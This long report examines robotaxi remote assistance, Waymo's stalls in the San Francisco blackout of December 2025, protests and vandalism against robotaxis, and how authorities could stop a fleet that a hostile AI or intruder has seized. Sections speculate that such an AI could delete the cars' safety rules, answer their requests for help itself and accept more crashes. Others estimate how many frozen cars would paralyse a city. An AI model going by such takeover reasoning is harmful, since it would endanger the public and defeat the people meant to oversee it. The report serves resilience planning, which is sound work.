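*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarizes the seven companies' replies. Its first finding is that every company refused to disclose how often its staff help the cars. Waymo called the number a trade secret. May Mobility wrote that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead.

Waymo also said it couldn't share its ratio of operators to vehicles, although the same letter gives the number of assistants on duty and the number of cars.

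Markey's office found that Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driver's license, not an American one. The office also compared the delays on the link:

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140, worst case 500 |
| Waymo | 150 (US), 250 (abroad) |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to staff, 80 back |
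| Zoox | worst case 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | not disclosed |

The senator's staff treated the longer delays as a danger and cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. They acknowledged that nobody has established such a limit for remote staff who only advise the car. The concern applies most to Tesla, whose remote staff may drive the cars themselves, but Tesla gave no figure for its delays.

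A driverless car may act on a wrong answer from a remote assistant, at least when its own software is unsure. National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

For endurance, how often cars need help is the most important missing number. Suppose that on some fraction of trips a car really can't go on without an answer, that nobody answers, and that the car then stays stuck for good. At 16 trips a day, half the fleet would be stuck after:

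| Trips that need a person's answer | Time until half the cars are stuck |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 20 hours |
| 1 in 100 | about 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 6 weeks |

Real cars would last longer than this, because a delivery van that blocks a street usually drives away eventually. But the range is so wide that outsiders can't tell whether a fleet without remote staff would stop within a day or run for weeks, even if its original software stayed in place.

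### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

A substation fire on a Saturday before Christmas cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may also request confirmation from remote staff before it goes, and it waits for the answer. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Released a Revealing Postmortem on Its San Francisco Blackout Meltdown*, Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. San Francisco has far fewer than 7,000 traffic signals, so the figure must be a count of crossings.

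Two filings to the state regulator give the times of the day's events. One is by Waymo (2026), and the other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them. |
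| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car so that other units can get in. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to call cars back because some of its own sites have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car that is blocking an ambulance. |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a car blocking Grant Avenue near a fire. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. |
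| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall. |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally phoned Waymo's co-chief executive and asked her to get the cars off the road, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

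At first, Waymo would not tell the state how many cars had stopped. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car met the state's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help.

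This number counts stops, but several accounts have reported it as a count of cars. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which can't be right because there were only 829 cars in the area. On average, each car made just under two such stops.

The figure probably overstates how many cars were stuck. Waymo says that some stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each case. In over 96% of cases, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA counts at least 63 of these retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage.

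Some of the cars that looked disabled had parked because Waymo told its fleet to pull over so that it could bring the cars back to the depots in waves. Gizmodo points out that people posted pictures of these parked cars next to pictures of cars blocking intersections.

The city's records suggest the opposite. They show 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a bus or streetcar, delaying one of them by 41 minutes. The records probably leave out a lot, because city staff were busy with the emergency and often didn't write things down.

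### Why the cars waited

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals. It also admitted that a surge in confirmation requests had created a backlog and that slow answers had added to the congestion.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written in the first days after the blackout, law professor Bryant Walker Smith openly speculated about several other explanations. The first was that the cars had lost their wireless link. This may have happened to some cars, since the outage did disrupt mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). But Waymo's filing describes requests that arrived and then waited too long, which a dead link would not produce.

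He also thought the staff might have given answers that the cars rejected, but no public evidence confirms or rules this out. His remaining suggestion, that companies manage the queue of requests badly, fits Waymo's account best. Pictures from that night show some robotaxis blocking others. If staff help the cars strictly in order, they may tell a car to go while another robotaxi is still blocking it.

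The standard definition of a minimal risk condition has no lower limit, so a stop in the middle of an intersection can count as one. Smith says a car that pauses in a traffic lane until a person answers, when a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't deserve to be called Level 4.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on autonomous vehicle safety, attributed the Waymo stalls after San Francisco's power outage to an "operational management failure" rather than to driving, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He and Missy Cummings of George Mason University think companies should need extra permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Koopman is especially worried about an earthquake.

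The dark signals in the blackout may have been new to Waymo, which called the event a novel challenge, but the trouble with its hotline was not. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor. The record supports Koopman on this point. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's Sam Cooper conceded at a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had not performed well.

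### How a queue gets out of hand

A small shortage of assistants can produce long waits. Suppose ten assistants each take one minute per request, so together they answer 600 an hour. If 900 requests arrive in the first hour, 300 are left over at the end of it. A car that sends a request then has 300 others ahead of it and waits 30 minutes.

> wait at the end of the overload = (requests per hour ÷ answers per hour − 1) × hours of overload

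Only the ratio of requests to assistants matters, so 90 requests an hour and one assistant would produce the same half-hour wait. With fifteen assistants there would be almost no queue, but in practice the company would want a few more because requests come in bursts.

The queue also remains after the overload ends. If the operator stops taking passengers after the first hour and new requests fall to 300 an hour, the ten assistants reduce the backlog by 300 an hour and need another hour to clear it. In San Francisco, the overload lasted from roughly 5 p.m. until Waymo suspended service at 5:55, and reports of stuck cars peaked in the two hours after that. A queue would produce this pattern, though some people may have reported late.

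The example doesn't reconstruct that evening, because Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how many of its 70 assistants were free. With 7,000 crossings in the whole day, 900 questions an hour about dark signals is probably too many. But the example also leaves out that, in the real queue, each car waiting in an intersection slowed the traffic around it, which created new situations where other cars needed help.

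The simplest fix is to reduce how often the cars request help. Waymo can now give them more context by marking an area as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals sets off an alarm. These changes should help in the next blackout. They also show that little of the December problem was physical. The cars had power and working sensors, but they were waiting for permission that Waymo required in some situations.

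### Fetching the cars that can't move

When advice doesn't help, somebody has to go to the car. Waymo has its own roadside assistance crews, who drive a stuck car away or arrange a tow. Motional sends field staff from nearby. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck even though, according to the city's fire chief, the company had a team ready to take manual control of them (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026).

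The job of moving a stopped robotaxi often falls to whoever gets there first. According to the SFMTA filing, San Francisco firefighters first try to direct a robotaxi in their way with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

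Waymo knows of two times that happened during the December 20 blackout, while the city documented at least four. At the March hearing, both sides agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews, according to SFCTA.

With a seized fleet, the last step of that routine might not work, because an intruder might have removed the company's ability to hand over the controls. A tow truck can move a car without using its software, but a heavy electric car with locked wheels usually has to go on a flatbed or small wheeled dollies, which takes longer than driving it away.

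In a Fast Company investigation summarized by the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, Cummings estimates that a robotaxi holdup lasts about 20 minutes on average. If a crew needs another 20 minutes to reach the car, the 63 retrievals on December 20 took about 42 hours of crew time. If all 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area ran out of power on the street, retrieving them at the same rate would take 800 hours of crew time, or 16 hours of nonstop work for 50 tow trucks. Most cars were able to leave by themselves during the blackout, but nearly every car with an empty battery would need a truck.

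The smallest roadside job is closing a door. The Jaguars can't shut their own doors, and Waymo's software prevents a car from setting off with one open, so a rider who fails to close one can strand the car. In Los Angeles, tow truck drivers have taken such jobs through an app called Honk for around $20. In early 2026, Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash confirmed a trial in Atlanta that offered the work to nearby delivery drivers. One offer paid $6.25, plus $5 once the door was shut. The job should become rarer because Waymo's newer Ojai has powered sliding doors.

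A hijacker could delete the rule about open doors, and the car would drive with its door flapping until something knocked it off.

### Which of these jobs could an AI do?

Remote assistance consists of looking at pictures and sending back short answers, so it is the easiest part of the work for software to take over, and the companies' own software has already taken over some of it. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote requests were about unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved how its cars change lanes and steer around things, that share fell to about 6%, according to Motional's letter, though the total number of requests may not have fallen. Waymo says its requests per mile have dropped materially but gives no number.

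A hostile AI capable of seizing a fleet could very probably answer the cars' questions about things like traffic cones. It would make mistakes, but trained people do too, as the school bus case shows, and an intruder would care less about the mistakes. It could also avoid some questions altogether. For example, it could delete the rule that makes a car wait for confirmation at a dark signal, and accept more crashes.

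If somebody cut the network link, only a smaller model on the car's own computer could still give advice, and its advice would probably be worse.

| Job | Who does it now | Could an AI without a body do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a car may go | remote assistant | yes, or remove the question |
| Suggest a way around an obstacle | remote assistant | probably |
| Talk to police, book a tow truck | Waymo's senior remote team | probably |
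| Shut a Jaguar's door | gig worker, tow truck driver | no |
| Change a flat tire | mechanic | no |
| Move a car with an empty battery | tow truck crew | no |

If a fleet's workers all walked out, losing the remote assistants would thus matter less to an intruder than losing the workers who plug in the cars, even though the assistants keep the cars moving in ordinary service. For the same reason, the events of December 20 are a poor guide to how a seized fleet would fare.

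Some human judgment would still be hard to replace. For example, a system may be unable to interpret a firefighter's shouted instructions if it has no information about the gas leak behind them.

### Stopped cars as roadblocks

A single stopped robotaxi held up the ambulance on December 20. Elsewhere that day, six Waymo cars blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo.

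Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, asked how many stopped cars it would take to paralyze a city. They imagined an attacker disabling many internet-connected cars at once, turning each into an obstacle where it stands, and did not consider how the attack would work.

They began with a computer simulation of a straight three-lane road, on which each driver follows the car in front and changes lanes when that helps. After 100 seconds of normal traffic, they froze a random selection of cars and let the others try to get past. They repeated this in light and heavy traffic, freezing anywhere from none to all of the cars. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs and moved much more slowly in the rest.

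Traffic stopped because frozen cars happened to stand side by side across every lane. An ordinary jam builds up over time as more cars arrive, but such a wall exists from the moment the cars freeze. This allowed the researchers to replace the simulation with a formula. For a road with two lanes and the same number of frozen cars in each, it reads:

> chance of a blocked road = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × n), with p = (14 m ÷ length) × (2 − 14 m ÷ length)

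Here n is the number of frozen cars in each lane, and p is the chance that a given pair, one from each lane, is less than 14 meters apart. If the gap is smaller than that, which is twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic, a third car can't pass between them from one lane into the other.

A two-lane road one kilometer long with six frozen cars in each lane has 36 such pairs, and each has a 2.8% chance (p) of blocking the road. The chance that at least one pair does so is 64%, which Vivek and colleagues round to about 60%. Six cars per kilometer in each lane is less than 5% of the number in bumper-to-bumper traffic. With a third lane, three cars have to line up to block the road, and the paper's general formula gives a chance of only about 15%. On a two-lane block of 100 meters with the same density of frozen cars, the chance is about 10%.

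The researchers then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan and checked which intersections a driver could still reach. Results depended on the number of frozen cars per kilometer of lane:

| Frozen cars per km of lane | Effect on Manhattan |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | small areas cut off, nearly every hospital and fire station reachable |
| About 13 | the street network breaks into separate pieces |
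| Above about 20 | almost all roads blocked |
| Above about 30 | a hospital reachable only from its own intersection |

The city's street network as a whole stayed connected with fewer than about 2,500 frozen cars, which left more than 95% of its street segments open. But in one random run, 2,500 frozen cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighborhood just south of Central Park.

Waymo's 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area are well below 2,500 and spread over more ground than Manhattan. If they all stopped at random places, they would probably cause bad local jams but leave most of the city passable. That could change, because Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If the San Francisco area kept its present share of about a quarter, it would have around 5,000.

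The model has several weaknesses, and they don't all push the same way:

- For a street with a single lane, the formula gives a 100% chance of a blockage however few cars are frozen. It therefore exaggerates the damage from small numbers of cars.
- Nobody in the model drives on the sidewalk, uses the oncoming lane or tows anything away. In San Francisco, firefighters were moving cars within minutes.
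- The cars stop at random positions. Robotaxis at dark signals stop at intersections, which the model ignores, and one car there can hold up traffic in several directions. An intruder would not choose at random either.
- No attack of this kind has happened, so there is nothing to compare the Manhattan result with. The researchers could only check the formula for single roads, against their simulation and against recorded positions of real cars in American traffic, and it matched both closely.

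They also ran a separate traffic simulation on a grid like Manhattan's and found that cars slowed down well before the streets were fully blocked. The threshold of 13 cars per kilometer therefore marks near-total failure, and a city would be in serious trouble before reaching it. The events of December 20 support this, since San Francisco had at most 829 Waymo cars in the affected area, and most of them were moving most of the time.

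Private cars pose a greater risk than robotaxis in this model. The four largest makers each account for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. If an attacker froze all of one maker's cars during rush hour, the chance of breaking up Manhattan's street network would be over 40%. With two makers, it would be over 95%. These estimates assume that every car from the affected makers is connected, which was far from true in 2019. A related study, *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), estimates that about 20% of US vehicles are connected and lists fleet-wide hacks among the greatest threats to connected vehicles.

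Vivek and colleagues suggest splitting the cars' communications among separate networks. If a city had 20 of them, each handling 5% of its connected cars, hacking any one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the street network. A robotaxi company could similarly divide its fleet into groups so that no single login or update server can reach more than one. Waymo may already do this, but it has not said so publicly.

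## How have people physically stopped robotaxis?

People have deliberately stopped robotaxis with traffic cones, knives, parked cars and fire, whereas the stalls in Wuhan and in San Francisco's blackout were unintended. The cars people stopped deliberately were all still running their owners' software. In most cases that software had probably already slowed or halted the car, to avoid hitting the people in its way, before anyone touched it.

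### The cone protests of 2023

Safe Street Rebel is a loose group of anonymous activists in San Francisco who want fewer cars and better public transit. Their earlier, smaller stunts included blocking vehicles parked in bike lanes in 2022, with signs reading "So sorry, just a minute" (Mission Local, 2023).

In early July 2023, the group announced a "Week of Cone". The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, planned to vote on July 13 on whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group posted a video inviting people to put a traffic cone on the hood of an empty driverless car. One of its tweets got about 4.6 million views.

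The activists' main complaint was that robotaxis block buses and emergency vehicles and add to traffic. They also called the cars "a surveillance nightmare". The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* also lists objections to tire particles and to emissions from making batteries. City officials shared at least the first complaint. The fire chief had counted 66 incidents involving the cars since May 2022, and in some they ran over fire hoses or drove into active fire scenes.

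An NPR reporter watched two masked people run into a street and set a traffic cone on a driverless car's hood. The car's side lights began to flash orange and it stayed where it was, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023).

Mission Local followed four members on the night of July 8. They set off by bicycle at about 9:30 p.m. with cones in their baskets and had stopped one Waymo and two Cruise cars by 11. One attempt failed when a passenger they hadn't seen through the dark windows swore at them. The group's rules were to leave cars with riders alone and to avoid bus stops and cars in the middle of intersections. On their best night that week they stopped about ten cars, and they sometimes caught the same Cruise car more than once. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reports that they stopped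 dozens of cars in two weeks.

Accounts differ on what it took to restart a car stopped by a cone. NPR reported that the car would stay frozen until somebody removed the cone, while KSL TV reported that a technician had to come and reset it. The activists said that company staff could arrive within ten minutes. Waymo and Cruise gave regulators a similar figure for accidents, saying they took 10 to 14 minutes on average to respond, according to Fortune (2023).

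The fleets therefore lost very little driving time to the cones. Waymo ran about 100 cars in San Francisco at any time that summer, and Cruise ran about 300 at night. If the ten cars stopped on the activists' best night each stood still for 14 minutes, the companies lost under two and a half hours of driving, out of the 3,200 hours that 400 cars would provide in an eight-hour night. Cruise told Taylor that the activists had little impact on its fleet.

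Waymo called the protest vandalism, said the group misunderstood how its cars work, and promised to report interference to the police. Cruise pointed to its free rides for late-night workers and said blocking its cars could cause congestion for residents. The city's transit agency had itself complained about stalled robotaxis, but it did not endorse actions that might stall more of them.

On August 10, after six and a half hours of public comment, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved both applications by three votes to one. The change was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Both companies could already give free driverless rides throughout the city at any time, according to the commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023). Before the vote, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in some areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.,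 and Waymo could charge only with a safety driver on board. Safe Street Rebel responded to the decision by promising more cones.

Regulators soon restricted Cruise far more than the activists had. About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles made the company halve its fleet. That fall, a Cruise car ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. Cruise then lost its state permits after allegedly misleading regulators about how bad the crash was, according to KQED's *Suspect in 17 Waymo Tire-Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras, Investigators Say*. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. These restrictions worked because Cruise obeyed the regulators, which an intruder would not do.

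### Why a cone worked

Neither company answered NPR's question about why a cone disabled its cars, so the explanations come from outsiders:

- The software takes the cone for a construction hazard that it must not pass, according to Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*. Mission Local similarly reported that the cars treat cones as a sign of an emergency.
- The cone keeps the roof-mounted cameras and lidar from working properly, according to The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon*.

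Both may be true. A cone on the hood moves with the car, so software that refuses to drive through cones will detect one directly ahead wherever it steers. The cone also blocks part of the car's view, which could now trigger Waymo's rule that a car stops if it detects tampering with its sensors.

Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that ordinary objects on the road can make driverless cars halt or swerve, partly because their developers make the software as cautious as possible. He had worked with open-source data, not Waymo's or Cruise's software.

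On either explanation, the cone left the motors, brakes and battery untouched. The software was programmed to stop the car until a person intervened when it detected that it could not drive safely. An intruder who seized the car could delete that rule, and the car would drive off with the cone on its hood. The cone weighs only a few pounds and would probably fall off at the first sharp turn. The protests worked because the companies had made their cars cautious, so they give no reason to expect that a cone would stop a hijacked one.

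It is less clear whether a cone on the hood still stops an ordinary Waymo. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors accused a man of diving onto a Waymo's hood and putting a cone over its roof sensors, but the District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) does not mention whether the car stopped.

The most recent case is in Denver, where Waymo began driverless service in September 2026. By late November, police had linked one man to about 30 egg attacks on its cars. He sometimes stopped his Toyota in front of a Waymo and then put cones around it "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", according to the police report quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Because his own car was also in the way, it is unclear whether the cones alone would have stopped the Waymo.

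Cones in the road confused Waymo's cars in Santa Monica in 2025 and made them stop. But three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone in November 2026, and highway crews normally mark such zones with cones or barrels. Cones probably still stop today's cars much of the time, but nobody has published a test.

### Knives, fire and angry crowds

On February 10, 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations, a crowd destroyed a Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown. At about 9:25 p.m., 10 to 15 people surrounded the car as it drove along Jackson Street, according to KTVU's *Waymo autonomous vehicle vandalized, set on fire in San Francisco*. They painted graffiti on it, smashed its windows and threw a firework inside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco's Chinatown* (2024). The car had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. Reuters, in a report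 carried by the Times of San Diego (2024), called the attack the most destructive on a driverless vehicle in the United States up to then.

Reports describe the Chinatown car as moving when the crowd surrounded it, but also as having stopped in the middle of a crowded street. Both could be true if the car stopped for the people around it, as a Waymo normally would. A human driver might have honked and crept forward, or panicked and hit somebody.

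In June 2024, somebody slashed the tires of 20 Waymo cars in San Francisco within three days. Prosecutors charged a 36-year-old woman, who pleaded not guilty. Most press reports gave the number as 17 because the San Francisco District Attorney (2024) announced 17 counts of vandalism, but the announcement also links those counts to an earlier case involving a convoy of three other Waymos. Police also accused her of damaging seven other vehicles.

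The alleged slasher worked alone and attacked Waymos, some with passengers on board, in neighborhoods from the Tenderloin to the Sunset. Investigators connected the attacks using footage from the cars' cameras. The cars were almost certainly stopped or crawling, because it would be very hard to stab the tire of a faster-moving car.

The worst losses came in Los Angeles on June 8, 2025, during protests against federal immigration raids. Protesters smashed the windows of a row of parked Waymos, slashed their tires, spray-painted them and set them on fire (Time, 2025). Footage from the next day showed the burned-out remains of five cars (CBS News, *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles*, 2025). Waymo counted at least six damaged cars across several days. Analysts have estimated that each car is worth $150,000 to $200,000 (Mathews, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been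 vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*, 2025), which would make the five burned cars worth $750,000 to $1 million.

After protesters burned five Waymo cars in downtown Los Angeles, the company pulled the rest out of the area but kept operating elsewhere in the city. Waymo did not think the protesters had singled out its cars. The fires cleared the district of robotaxis only because Waymo chose to withdraw them.

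Attacks by one or two people have continued since:

- In July and August 2025, the man accused of the cone incident in San Francisco allegedly damaged three more Waymos, breaking a mirror, a roof sensor and a windshield and damaging tires. One of the cars had a passenger.
- In May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo late at night in San Francisco's Marina District. The rider told the San Francisco Chronicle that he sat trapped for about ten minutes while they shattered the windshield, and that he could not get customer service to move the car, as Barmann relates.
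- In July 2026, a man climbed onto a stopped Waymo at a busy intersection in East Hollywood and tore pieces off its lidar. The Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026) dates the arrest to Sunday, July 12, while *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) puts the attack on Saturday.

An empty Waymo burned in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, after it drove over a small firework in the street, according to CBS News' *Waymo looking into vehicles driving over fireworks in San Francisco*. It is not on this list because that account does not describe people deliberately stopping the car.

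The Denver eggs did no lasting damage, so the district attorney's office did not believe a crime had taken place. Waymo still had to take each car off the road for cleaning. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, and Cuthbertson put the cost at up to $2,000 per car, while Attack of the Fanboy gives about $2,000 for all the attacks so far. A seized car could keep driving with egg on its doors, but egg on its sensors might make them work less well.

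### Blocking a depot

In 2025, some neighbors of Waymo's two charging lots in Santa Monica blocked them, before the city tried to close the lots at night. They parked cars across the entrances, set out cones and stood in the way. Residents also used a tactic they called "stacking the Waymos", in which several people walked in front of one car so that other Waymos lined up behind it, according to RetailWire. Waymo called the police on residents six times and failed to get a temporary restraining order against one of them, according to Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints*.

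A Waymo stopped for a pedestrian because its software made it stop, while a car parked across a narrow entrance physically blocked the way. An intruder could order a two-ton robotaxi to push a small car aside, at some risk to its sensors and front suspension, but the robotaxi could not move a loaded dump truck.

Blockading a charging depot would hurt a seized fleet whether it kept cars out or in. Cars outside would have to charge elsewhere or run down, and cars inside couldn't reach the street even with full batteries. The neighbors in Santa Monica only delayed the cars, partly because they had to sleep and partly because Waymo could call the police. In an emergency, the police would presumably be trying to stop the cars too.

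### What emergency crews can do with a stopped car

California requires companies with driverless cars to write a plan for police and fire services. The plan must explain how to reach remote staff, tell whether the car is driving itself, turn off self-driving, and move the car safely. Operators also publish guides and run training. These measures work reasonably well in ordinary traffic stops. One night in September 2025, two officers saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and turned on their lights. The car pulled over, its window rolled down, and a Waymo employee spoke to them through a speaker, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025).

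Almost every part of that exchange would fail if an intruder controlled the car. The car might not pull over, and the voice from the speaker might be the intruder's.

Guides for handling crashed electric cars include steps that depend less on the software. Crews first keep the car from rolling, usually by wedging blocks against the wheels. They then switch it off and disconnect its low-voltage supply. This stops the car from driving, because the main battery feeds the motors through heavy switches that open without low-voltage power. The blocks alone would not hold a seized car, because an electric SUV under power could probably climb over them.

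The procedure differs between models, and crews need the right guide, some training and a car that stays still while they work. Burning cars are harder to deal with. During the Los Angeles protests, police warned people to stay away because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride.

### How police stop a car that won't stop

To end a chase with an ordinary driver, police can lay a strip of hollow spikes across the road, which lets the air out of the tires over several seconds. They can also surround the car with patrol cars and slow down together, or nudge one of its rear corners so that it spins. Some carmakers can slow a stolen car remotely at police request, but only if the car has a network connection and accepts the command.

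Many police chases end because the driver gives up, crashes or runs away on foot. A hijacked robotaxi could crash, but it would not give up or run away. Spikes would still ruin its tires. A human driver with four flat tires usually stops fairly soon, but software that doesn't respond to the damage could keep the car going on its rims for a few miles.

Police could use more force against an empty car than against one with a person inside, but they would first have to know that it was empty. Waymos carry passengers for several hours a day, and the activists in San Francisco couldn't always see through the windows from a few feet away.

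Police have already had to block a Waymo physically once, at the rolling roadblock in November 2026.

### Which methods depend on the car

The table starts with the methods that depend most on the car's software and ends with those that depend on it least.

| Method | What actually stops the car | Against a seized car |
|---|---|---|
| Cone on the hood or in the road | rule about obstacles, or about a blocked view | probably useless |
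| Police lights, hand signals, a call to the operator | rules and the operator's access | probably useless |
| Standing in front of it | rule against hitting people | useless and possibly fatal |
| Remote slowdown | network command | works only if the intruder has left that function alone |
| Breaking its sensors | lost view, plus a rule to stop | car drives badly but can still move |
| Light vehicle across its path | weight, plus a rule against collisions | may hold, or the car pushes past |
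| Slashed or spiked tires | loss of air | works, with a delay |
| Heavy vehicles on all sides | weight | works |
| Disconnecting its power | no energy reaches the motors | works once the car stands still |
| Fire | destruction | works, but leaves a toxic wreck in the road |

The evidence behind the lower half of the table is less encouraging than it looks. People have burned and slashed dozens of robotaxis, but in practically every case the car was parked or had stopped for them, and slashing a tire by hand requires the car to stand still.

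Spike strips and blocking the car with trucks avoid that problem because people can use them from a distance or from inside a heavy vehicle. They are therefore the most useful methods against a moving car, but protesters have never tried them on robotaxis.

### Stopping one car, or a thousand

Under normal conditions, one robotaxi is easy to stop. Four cyclists stopped three in an evening, and one person with a knife allegedly disabled 20 in three days. In Chinatown, 10 to 15 people attacked a single car, but they were part of a street party that got out of hand, and one or two of them could have stopped the car.

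Approaching a hijacked robotaxi on foot would be far more dangerous than approaching a normal one. Mission Local's reporter noticed that the activists could spot a driverless car from 60 feet away, a distance it covers in about 1.6 seconds at 25 mph. That was enough time to run into the road because the car would brake for them, but a hijacked car might not. Police officers have died laying spike strips in front of human drivers.

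Stopping a moving fleet would therefore require many police in vehicles. If stopping one robotaxi takes three patrol cars with two officers each, and half an hour including the drive to the next one, 300 officers in 50 teams could stop 100 robotaxis an hour. A fleet of 1,000 would take them ten hours, and by then nearly all the robotaxis would have empty batteries anyway, under the cautious power figures used earlier.

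Police and empty batteries together would stop the cars sooner than either alone. On the same assumptions, half of the 1,000 cars would be out of action after a little over three hours, compared with 5.6 hours if police did nothing. The last would stop in just under seven hours. The figure of half an hour per car is a guess, and the job would get slower toward the end, when the few cars still moving would be harder to find. San Francisco has between 1,500 and 2,000 police officers across all shifts, so sending 300 to do this job would be a serious strain on a day with many other emergencies.

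Stopping a parked fleet takes far fewer people. If a trained worker can disconnect or clamp a car in two minutes, ten workers could immobilize 300 in an hour, while a loaded truck across each gate kept the rest from leaving. The two Santa Monica lots together serve 56 cars, so a few heavy vehicles could block in all the cars charging there. Many depot workers are already familiar with the cars, and plugged-in cars are the easiest to catch because they would have to tear out the cable to leave.

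How hard it is to stop a fleet by hand therefore depends heavily on when people learn of the seizure. At four in the morning, when demand is low, a large share of the cars may be parked in a few lots whose addresses the city already has. At six in the evening, most of them are in traffic. Cars waiting empty at the curb between trips can also be reached, but only until they drive away.

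## Could authorities stop a fleet by cutting power, fuel or networks?

Stopping a thousand moving robotaxis one at a time would occupy hundreds of police officers for hours. A utility, a phone company or the fleet's operator could in principle act on all the cars at once, remotely. Some of these measures would affect millions of other people, and some would stop working once an intruder controlled the cars' software.

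### Switching off the chargers

Depot staff can stop charging sooner than anyone else. Large charging sites have a main switch and many fast chargers have an emergency button, so a manager who knows about the hijacking could end all charging within minutes. The electric utility can also cut off a single customer. If it can't do so from its control room, it has to send a crew, which might take an hour or more. The cut would also affect the site's lights, cameras and gates, but almost nobody else.

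If authorities cut the power, an intruder couldn't restore it by changing the cars' software. But the cut wouldn't affect a car already on the road until it needed to charge. Based on the cautious figures used earlier, half the fleet would still be driving five and a half hours later.

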